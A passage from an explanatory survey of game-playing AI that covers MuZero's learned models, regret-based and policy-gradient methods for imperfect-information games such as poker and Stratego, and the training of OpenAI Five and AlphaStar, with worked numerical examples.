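But that function is not the value function of any policy in the corridor. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model give each policy its correct value function. Even when this requirement covers all policies, many models can meet it, and an optimal policy in any of those models is also optimal in the environment. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard. But optimal planning is guaranteed only if the values are correct for every deterministic policy,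 and MuZero learns only from games that its own policies played. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for proofs that MuZero-style learning works in a simpler setting, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

### What MuZero still receives

MuZero still gets some information from its environment and designers. The environment lists the legal moves at the root of each search and supplies the rewards, including who won. The designers chose how to encode boards and moves. Deeper in the tree, the search can include any move, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also run past the end of a game, and training teaches the model to keep predicting the same result after that point.

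MuZero can plan without a simulator, but to learn how, it needs to play extensively in one that enforces the rules on every move. For each board game, 1,000 TPUs generated self-play games while 16 trained the network. In Atari, the agent saw 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of play.

### Results

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go when both used 800 simulations per move. MuZero's network was somewhat smaller, with 16 residual blocks compared with AlphaZero's 20.

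MuZero set new records on the 57 Atari games for both median and mean human-normalised score. The table also includes LASER, a model-free actor-critic agent with a replay buffer.

| Agent | Frames per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | – |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

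MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 games and the human tester in 51. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and did worse than random play on Skiing and Solaris. A learned model is little help in Montezuma's Revenge, because it can't predict a reward the agent has never found.

*Reanalyze* is a version of MuZero that learns more from each frame. Stored games remain accurate, but the search results saved with them come from an older, weaker network. Reanalyze therefore repeats the search on old positions with the latest network and uses the new move probabilities as the target in 80 percent of updates. It also samples each stored state twice on average, versus 0.1 times in standard MuZero. EfficientZero later learned from far less data still.

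### How much the search contributes

In Go, MuZero kept improving with longer searches. It was trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but with up to 10 seconds it still matched AlphaZero, which searched using the exact rules. This is strong evidence that MuZero's learned model of Go is accurate far beyond the five steps it was trained to predict.

In Atari, by contrast, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and declined a little. The agent played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without looking ahead. The network had apparently learned most of what the search could add.

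Search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, but more simulations led to much higher scores. Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training objective with R2D2's Q-learning objective and removed the search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score, about the same as R2D2's. The researchers suggest that search gives the network better targets to learn from than Q-learning does.

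### Where the model goes wrong

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well trained models predict the rewards of a given sequence of actions, using 80 agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. Predictions were nearly perfect for a step or two but worsened over the five or ten steps used in training, even for the agent's own policy. They were worse still for actions the agent rarely took. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. This matters for planning because a search can't find a good plan if the model wrongly predicts that the plan will turn out badly.

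He and colleagues then removed the search's learned guidance by giving every action the same prior and replacing the value network with random rollouts inside the model. With the exact simulator, this search found good actions. With MuZero's model, it did much worse on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. Restoring the learned prior helped, partly by saving time and partly by steering the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. They suspect that MuZero succeeds less because of planning than because the model gives the network a richer way to represent values and policies. That fits the Atari results but is hard to reconcile with Go, which they did not test.

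In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images. In 9 × 9 Go and in Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the reconstructed boards were clear after several imagined moves but blurry after about twenty. In Atari, small moving objects were reconstructed least accurately, and the ball in Breakout was sometimes missing before the model had imagined a single step. The extra network also trained the model to retain visual detail, so an ordinary MuZero may well retain less.

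They found two reasons why play survives these errors. The search averages many values, and in Go the model overestimated some and underestimated others, so the errors partly cancelled. In Pong the errors didn't cancel, but they stopped growing. In one Gomoku search that continued after Black had won, White also completed a row of five, but the predicted value still favoured Black. On average, such values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. Averaging has limits, since searches of several thousand simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, although larger searches continued to help in Go and Gomoku.

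### Many actions, chance and short searches

The original search lists every possible action, which is impossible for a robot with ten motors. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) presents Sampled MuZero, which draws a limited number of actions and searches only those. If it draws them from the policy network, an action that comes up in 12 of 20 draws gets a prior of 0.6. The method corrects for how the actions were drawn, so its result approaches that of a search over all actions as the sample grows. Sampled MuZero learned simulated motor-control tasks, and it still played Go strongly when it considered only a small fraction of the moves.

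MuZero's dynamics function also predicts a single next state, which doesn't suit a game with dice. *Stochastic MuZero*, a variant that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers, splits each step in two. The model first predicts an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon position after a player has moved but before the next roll. It then predicts the probability of each chance outcome and the state that follows it.

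*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that losses like MuZero's can favour the wrong model when predictions are random, because they can compare one random prediction with one real outcome. Suppose a move wins 70 percent of the time, and the model can predict only a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0. A correct model predicts a win 70 percent of the time, so its prediction differs from the real outcome in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of cases. A model that always predicts a win is wrong in only 30 percent. Training therefore favours the second model, although it values the move at 1 instead of 0.7. Voelcker and colleagues correct the training by drawing several predictions and subtracting their variance. They also prove that a model without randomness can get the expected values right one step ahead, for instance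 by predicting a single state worth 0.7. This supports the common practice of using such models, though random ones did better in some of their experiments.

The policy network also learns little from searches of only two or four simulations, because the visit counts mostly reflect the probabilities it already assigned to the moves. *Gumbel MuZero* (Danihelka and colleagues, 2022) draws a few candidate moves at random, favoring likelier ones, and divides the simulations equally among them. It then drops the worse half and repeats. With four candidates and 16 simulations, each candidate gets two, and the best two then get four more each. The network learns from the moves' estimated values instead of their visit counts. As He and colleagues note, this gave strong results in Go with as few as two simulations per move. *TransZero* (2025) saves time by using a transformer network to expand many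 parts of the tree in parallel.

### Choosing the quality of each video frame

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) applied MuZero to a practical problem. A video encoder assigns each frame a number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely to store it. Lower numbers preserve more detail but use more data, and the whole video must stay below a target size. If a clip begins with someone talking and ends with fast sport, the encoder should save data for the second half, so choosing these numbers requires planning.

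Some clips are much harder to compress than others, so it is hard to weigh quality against size in the same way for all of them. Mandhane and colleagues instead compared the agent with its own past results. For each clip and target size, the system keeps running averages of the agent's quality and of how far it exceeded the target, so the standard rises as the agent improves. A new attempt scores 1 if it beats these averages and −1 if it does worse. Quality counts only when both the new attempt and the past average are within the size limit.

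On 3,062 five-second clips, MuZero produced files that averaged 6.28 percent smaller than those from the standard controller in libvpx, a widely used open-source encoder, at the same quality. It also kept to the size limits better. The team measured quality by pixel error and considered only 480p video, so the figure may not hold for higher resolutions or for perceived quality.

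## How do agents play games with hidden information?

AlphaZero's search requires a fully known position, but in poker some cards are hidden. In the board game Stratego, players see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. Game theorists say that such games have *imperfect information*. The term also covers games in which both players move at once, since neither knows the other's choice. In games with imperfect information, the best policy often randomizes its moves, and the value of a move can depend on how often the player makes it.

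### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play and currently favours rock. Paper scores best against a copy of this agent, so training makes paper more likely. Once paper dominates, scissors scores best, and after that rock again. The policy can keep cycling like this throughout training. Q-learning also settles on the single action with the highest value, so an opponent who knows that action wins every game.

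Playing each move a third of the time solves this, because every reply then averages zero. If both players do so, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium policy and alternates seats can't lose on average. However, this policy only ties on average with someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every game.

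*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as the average winnings of the best possible opponent, who plays half the games in each seat:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')\Bigr],$$

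where $J$ is the first player's expected return. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. A policy of 50 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors has an exploitability of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, because the best reply is always paper.

### Learning from regret

*Regret matching* finds equilibria by keeping a running total for each move: how much more the player would have earned by always making that move. In the next round, the player chooses among the moves with positive totals, in proportion to their size:

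$$\pi_{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_T(a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(b),\,0)}.$$

If no total is positive, the player picks at random.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss counts double whenever either player chooses scissors. Its equilibrium is 40 percent rock, 40 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. In the table, two regret-matching players start with equal probabilities for all three moves, so their policies stay identical. Each player therefore earns zero on average in every round, and a move's regret for the round equals its expected payoff against the current policy.

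| Round | Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Value of each move | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.67 | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 2 | −1.33, 1, 0.67 |

The policy still swings from one extreme to another. By round 4 it plays only paper, which loses 2 points a game to scissors. But the *average* of the four policies is 42 percent rock, 50 percent paper and 8 percent scissors, and the best opponent wins only 0.25 points a game against it. After the fifth round this figure rises again, to 0.37, but in the long run total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average policy's exploitability shrinks towards zero.

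### From one decision to a whole game

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, runs a separate regret-matching learner for every *information state*, meaning everything a player knows at a decision. In poker that is the player's own cards, the cards on the table and the bets so far. The learner at information state $I$ values action $a$ at

$$v(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} P_{-i}(h)\,u(h,a).$$

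The sum runs over the full situations $h$ that the player can't tell apart. $P_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent bring about $h$, assuming the player does everything possible to get there, and $u(h,a)$ is the expected payoff from taking $a$ and then following the current policies. The word "counterfactual" refers to that assumption about the player's earlier actions.

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be dealt aces, which win, or a weak hand, which loses. It bets 100 into a pot of 100 whenever it has aces and bluffs the same amount with half its weak hands. Calling gains 200 against a bluff and loses 100 against aces, so its counterfactual value is 0.25 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, the same as folding. If the opponent bluffed with every weak hand, calling would be worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. The player's regret for not calling would build up until it started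 to call, and the opponent's regret for bluffing would then build up too.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) repeatedly visits the whole game tree, and in two-player zero-sum games its average policy converges to an equilibrium. By 2015 a version of it had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the no-limit form has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Earlier programs reduced this number to about 10¹⁴ by merging similar hands and allowing few bet sizes. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 thousandths of a *big blind* (the larger forced bet) per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

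### Why a hand can't be searched on its own

A Go program can ignore how a position arose, but in poker the value of a bluff depends on how the same player would have bet with other cards. If the opponent in the example never bet with aces, every bet would be a bluff, and calling would always be right.

In a game with hidden information, the best strategy in one part of the game can depend on the payoffs in another part. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin that only player 1 sees. Player 1 can either sell the coin or let player 2 guess how it landed. Selling gains player 1 an average of $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses an average of $0.50 if it landed tails. If player 2 guesses, player 1 loses $1 when the guess is right and gains $1 when it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25 percent of the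 time, because player 1 then does equally well on average by selling or by letting player 2 guess, whichever way the coin landed. If the sale values are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75 percent of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same.

Ordinary lookahead does not account for such dependencies. If player 1 in the double-scissors game looks one move ahead and assigns each resulting position its equilibrium value, all three values are zero, so player 1 has no reason to choose 40, 40 and 20 percent over any other policy.

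The simplest way to solve a *subgame*, the part of the game still to come, is to assume that the opponent has followed a precomputed strategy so far, but the opponent can exploit this assumption. Suppose that strategy had player 1 offer the guess three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When player 1 offered the guess, the coin would be heads 60 percent of the time, so player 2 would always guess heads. Player 1 could then sell the coin whenever it was heads and offer the guess whenever it was tails, earning an average of $0.75 a game instead of nothing. *Safe* subgame solving prevents this by giving the opponent an extra option while the computer solves the subgame. With each possible coin or hand, the opponent may decline to enter the subgame and take what it could have earned against the precomputed strategy. The solution then can't be more exploitable than the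 strategy it replaces.

### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

*DeepStack*, built mainly at the University of Alberta, solves a new subgame at every decision. It tracks the probability of each hand it could hold, given its play so far, and an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. It then uses CFR to search for a strategy that keeps the opponent's expected winnings within those limits. DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand for both players. Those values depend on both players' hand probabilities, so the program reruns the network at each CFR iteration. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated situations. With few bet sizes in the lookahead, a decision took under five seconds on one graphics card.

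In late 2016 the poker program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won by an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand, or 0.486 after a statistical correction for luck. Only 11 players finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, and its lead of 0.070 big blinds per hand over the other was not significant. The result is weaker evidence of DeepStack's skill than the margin suggests, because entrants described themselves as professionals and only the top three received prizes. A separate test for exploitable weaknesses found some worth more than 3 big blinds per hand in older programs, but none in DeepStack. That test gives only a lower limit on exploitability, so a better search might have found some.

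*Libratus*, by Brown and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition in January 2017 and beat four leading poker specialists by 0.147 big blinds per hand, with a standard deviation of 0.039. It played the first half of each hand from a precomputed strategy, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). It then solved the rest of the game in real time, adding detail as play went on and including the exact bets its opponents made.

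Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown as recalling that the team gave the professionals a log of all the program's hands each night, and the professionals still lost. Libratus also made huge overbets, sometimes about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. These are hard to answer because, by the earlier arithmetic, a larger bet can be a bluff more often before calling becomes profitable. If every bet is either an unbeatable hand or a bluff, a bet of 100 into a pot of 100 leaves the caller indifferent between calling and folding when one bet in three is a bluff. For a bet of 10,000 into 100, the share is almost half. Brown says overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes play.

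*Pluribus* extended the approach to six-player poker in 2019 and beat elite professionals. It reduced the computation needed for lookahead by letting each player choose among several precomputed strategies at the point where the search stopped. In the double-scissors game, this is like letting player 2 choose a reply after the search has set player 1's probabilities. If player 1 plays rock too often, player 2 can reply with paper, so player 1 does better by mixing moves. With more than two players, following an equilibrium no longer guarantees against losing, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results.

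### Bringing search into training

DeepStack learned its values from randomly generated situations, an approach Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones at random. Their own agent, *ReBeL*, built at Facebook, generates its training situations through self-play with search, as AlphaZero does.

ReBeL treats the players' beliefs as part of the position. In a simplified poker game, each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose only a referee sees the cards. Each player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can then compute how likely each player is to hold each card. The strategy of the game is unchanged, but neither player knows anything the other doesn't. A position now includes 104 probabilities, 52 for each player,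 and a move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

If a position includes the players' beliefs, meaning the probabilities of each player's possible hidden information given what everyone has seen, it has a definite value that a network can learn. ReBeL uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to solve the next few moves, adds the resulting values to its training data, and continues from a later position. In a game without hidden information, it works much like AlphaZero. Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if its value estimates are accurate. A value network they trained on random beliefs for a reduced form of poker learned nothing useful.

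ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had done best of Libratus's four opponents, by an average of 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 thousandths per hand, with a standard deviation of 78. These margins are too uncertain to rank the two programs, but ReBeL used much less expert knowledge of poker.

*Student of Games* (2021) applied one algorithm to chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose location is mostly hidden. The algorithm combines guided search, self-play and game-theoretic reasoning, and approaches perfect play as computation and network capacity grow. It beat the strongest openly available poker agent and the best Scotland Yard agent. The paper reports strong play in chess and Go, but no new record.

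### Stratego and the pull of a reference policy

Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, few enough to list with a probability for each. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so ReBeL could not list a probability for each one.

DeepMind's *DeepNash*, presented in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), did not use search. To stop self-play from cycling, it changed the learning rule to *Regularised Nash Dynamics*, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. Training continues until the policy settles. That policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

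In the double-scissors game, with equal probabilities as the reference and a penalty weight of 1, play settles at 42.7 percent rock, 30.6 percent paper and 26.7 percent scissors, with an exploitability of 0.23. With a weight of 0.1, it settles at 41.3, 38.6 and 20.1 percent, with an exploitability of 0.02. A weaker penalty gives a better final policy but does less to stop the cycling. DeepNash handles this trade-off by updating the reference during training.

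In 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the Stratego website Gravon. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) objects that most strong players had left the site by then and that the opponents didn't know they were facing a program. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it met beat it.

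### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built their own Stratego program, *Ataraxos*, around a different way of controlling the penalty. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn by self-play. The approach builds on *magnetic mirror descent*, whose update Rudolph and colleagues give as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

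Here $q(a)$ is the value of an action and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards a reference policy $\rho$, and $\eta$ sets how far one update can move the policy. Ataraxos starts with a strong pull and large updates, then reduces both together. If the pull weakens too fast, the program improves quickly at first, but then its play becomes less random, stops improving and often becomes easy to exploit. If the pull weakens too slowly, the program never reaches its full strength.

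A third network learns from self-play games to predict the hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this *belief network*, plays out the candidate moves for up to 40 turns, and averages the predicted results. It then updates its move probabilities once more, as in training but for this decision only, and samples its move from them. If two moves are equally likely under the network and the reference, and the playouts value one 0.02 higher, that move's probability rises from 50 to 71 percent with the match settings of 0.02 for $1/\eta$ and 0.002 for $\alpha$.

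The search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Guessing the hidden pieces as if the opponent had played at random lowered the rating to 2,148. Removing the penalty for departing from the network's policy lowered it to 1,733, far below the program's rating without search.

Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a veteran of the championships calls the best player ever. Training took a week on 16 graphics processors and four days on four more, and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on its lead researcher's memory of how long training took.

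The match strongly suggests superhuman play, but it was short and involved one opponent. The games also weren't independent, because Niemeijer could adapt and knew that the program would not, which should have helped him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Neither result puts an upper bound on its exploitability, since a best response might exploit weaknesses that no person found in a few weeks. Ataraxos could not play DeepNash directly because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

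The same techniques worked in three other games, with separate training for each. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, Ataraxos played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players and won them all. It played three of the series without search, and the closest of these was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. In the other series, it used search and beat him by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws.

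In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, Ataraxos set records in games with two to five players. With two players, it averaged 24.65 of 25 points and got a perfect score in 78 percent of games. Its partners were copies of itself, so these scores don't show how well it would cooperate with people. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game that pits one player against a team of two, Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.199 points per deal over 10,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.015. It did not play *dou dizhu* against people.

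### Are the specialised methods needed?

Ataraxos relies largely on standard policy-gradient tools, including PPO's clipping. For years researchers had assumed that such methods would fail in games with hidden information, and built deep-learning versions of algorithms with proven convergence instead. One family of these algorithms trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies, another trains a best response to an equilibrium mixture of them, and a third adapts CFR.

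Rudolph and colleagues tested that assumption on five games that are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly but have 6 to 27 million information states each. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The researchers compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs, trying 50 settings of each algorithm in every game and retesting the best five. PPO and two similar methods did about equally well and were the best overall. DeepNash's learning rule and one of the best-response methods sometimes matched them, but the deep version of CFR was never competitive. Entropy may be the key. The settings that work reward randomness more strongly than is usual in single-agent problems, so researchers may have missed them in earlier comparisons.

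The study has limits, most of which Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. They tested one algorithm from each specialised family and stopped every run at 10 million steps, when exploitability still seemed to be falling. The policy-gradient methods also started from an entropy setting that had worked well in earlier research on magnetic mirror descent, while the others mostly started from their software defaults. Sokota, who led that earlier research, also co-wrote this study.

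Defenders of CFR can add that the comparison covered only model-free deep learning. It left out programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL, which run CFR during play. Rudolph and colleagues also used ordinary CFR, without a neural network, to compute the near-equilibrium policies for their head-to-head tests. A proof also matters most in games like Stratego and no-limit poker, where nobody can calculate exploitability and a program with a long winning record may still have a weakness. But practical programs often don't meet the conditions of their proofs. DeepStack's guarantee, for example, doesn't cover the reduced set of bets that made it fast enough to play.

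Researchers have also begun to prove guarantees for policy-gradient methods. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove that one such method approaches an equilibrium of a version of the game with a regularising penalty added. The result applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one, and it doesn't extend to PPO as programmers normally use it.

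## What did it take to play Dota 2 and StarCraft II?

In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, everyone acts at once and the game never pauses, unlike in poker and Stratego, where players take turns. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. StarCraft II usually has two players. Each picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which play quite differently, and runs an economy and an army that can grow to hundreds of units. In both games, players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings.

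In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) count about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game of Dota 2, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Each decision offers an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate that a StarCraft II player has about 10²⁶ choices at each step, because an order can go to any subset of the player's units. Neither agent searched ahead during play. OpenAI had expected to need new ideas for Dota 2, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a long task into subtasks. It later wrote that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale, and that achieving it took up most of the research.

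### One network, five heroes

OpenAI's system, *OpenAI Five*, receives about 16,000 numbers and categories that describe the game, rather than an image of the screen. A human player could find the same information but would have to click around the map to see it all. Rendering the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. A network with 159 million weights turns the game description into an action. Most of the weights are in a single LSTM (long short-term memory) layer, a type of recurrent layer. Five copies of the network, with the same weights but separate memories, control the five heroes.

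The team also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules determined which items heroes bought and the order in which they improved their abilities. In a small test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than with 17, so a larger pool may have been feasible, but the test covered only early training.

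OpenAI trained the network with PPO. A reward only for winning would have arrived once in 20,000 steps, so the team wrote a detailed reward function at the start of the project and barely changed it. Winning adds 5 points, a hero's death subtracts 1, and each unit of gold adds 0.006. The algorithm subtracts the enemy team's average reward, so one side's gain is the other's loss. It also shrinks every reward except the one for winning by 40 percent for each ten minutes of play, because heroes earn far more reward late in the game and the opening would otherwise have too little influence on training.

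A weight called *team spirit*, $\tau$, sets how much heroes share:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho,$$

where $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average. Suppose one hero collects 500 gold, worth 3 points, and the other four earn nothing. The average is 0.6. With $\tau$ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.28 points and each of the others 0.18. With $\tau$ at 1, all five receive 0.6. Sharing everything matches the real goal, but it makes it harder for a beginner to tell which hero's action brought the reward. The team therefore raised the weight from 0.3 to 1 as training went on.

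The shaped reward sped up training, but an agent could make some progress without it. In a small experiment that rewarded only wins and losses, the agent reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-coded program that beats beginners scores about 100. OpenAI Five eventually passed 250.

The agent played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against past versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat older strategies. Past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the chance of meeting it was proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Whenever the current agent beat that version, the score fell by $\eta/(Np_i)$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, $N$ the number of past versions and $p_i$ the chance of choosing this one. Versions that kept losing were therefore chosen less and less often. Dividing by $p_i$ made a rarely chosen version's score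 fall further with each loss, to make up for how seldom it played.

### Surgery on a trained network

Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions with different rules, and OpenAI kept adding inputs and actions. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been far too expensive, so the engineers carried the old weights into each new network, a process they called *surgery*. They did this successfully more than twenty times.

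Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the engineers add new inputs $x'$, such as the time until certain items appear. They extend the matrix with zeros:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x' \end{bmatrix} = Wx.$$

The weights for new inputs start at zero, so the new network initially plays exactly as the old one did, and training changes those weights if the inputs turn out to be useful. This didn't work when the team doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, because new units with all-zero weights would have stayed identical to one another. The engineers instead gave them random weights small enough not to hurt play. They introduced new actions gradually, in a growing share of training games. When they suddenly gave the network full control of buyback, which revives a dead hero for gold, it used the action badly at first and adapted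 the rest of its strategy to games full of such mistakes.

Surgery let the team move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match with the world champions, but it left the agent less skilled than it could have been. After the match, the team trained a fresh network, *Rerun*, from scratch with the final settings. After two months, and with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, Rerun was beating OpenAI Five in more than 98 percent of games. Much of the original computation had gone into working out how to build the system.

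By the time of that match, updating the network had taken 770 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. That figure leaves out the machines that played the games, and the updates accounted for only about 30 percent of the cost. Near the start of the project, OpenAI reported that the system played 180 years of Dota 2 a day on 256 graphics cards and 128,000 processor cores. At its peak, it used 1,536 graphics cards for the updates alone.

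Even at this scale, PPO needed very fresh data. In small experiments, learning slowed significantly when the data was delayed by about eight updates of the network that played the games, which is a few minutes in a run of months. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

### From defeat to the world champions

The table lists OpenAI Five's matches against strong teams from August 2018 on.

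| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese veterans | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

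The three August wins each took less than 25 minutes, while the five losses lasted 36 to 52 minutes. Berner and colleagues explain that the early agent favoured big group fights over gathering resources, so it either won quickly or fell behind and couldn't recover. Later versions gathered resources when they were losing.

OG lost the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. Before each game the teams took turns choosing heroes, and the restricted pool helped the program at this stage. With 17 heroes there are only 4.9 million possible line-ups, so OpenAI could estimate the chance of winning with each one beforehand. After OG's first choice in the first game, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 53 to 65 percent.

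Two games were too few to show whether a creative opponent could find a reliable way to win, so OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team left early, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, the system won 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once. People had little time to find and share a winning method, because OpenAI switched the agent off on 22 April, the day after the four-day event ended.

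### AlphaStar's network

DeepMind's AlphaStar, by contrast, first learned to imitate human players from replays. Throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, it was penalized for departing from that imitation policy.

A transformer, a network that relates every item in a list to every other, processes the list of visible units. *Scatter connections* place each unit's information at its position on a map, convolutional layers process the map, and an LSTM provides memory. The network chooses in sequence what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next observation, with each choice depending on the last, so it doesn't have to compare 10²⁶ options at once.

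Updates used an actor-critic method, with V-trace for the policy. During training, the critic also received the opponent's observations. The agent didn't need them during matches, because only the policy plays. In a test against fixed opponents, the average win rate was 82 percent when the critic had both sides' observations and 22 percent when it had only the agent's own.

### A league of opponents

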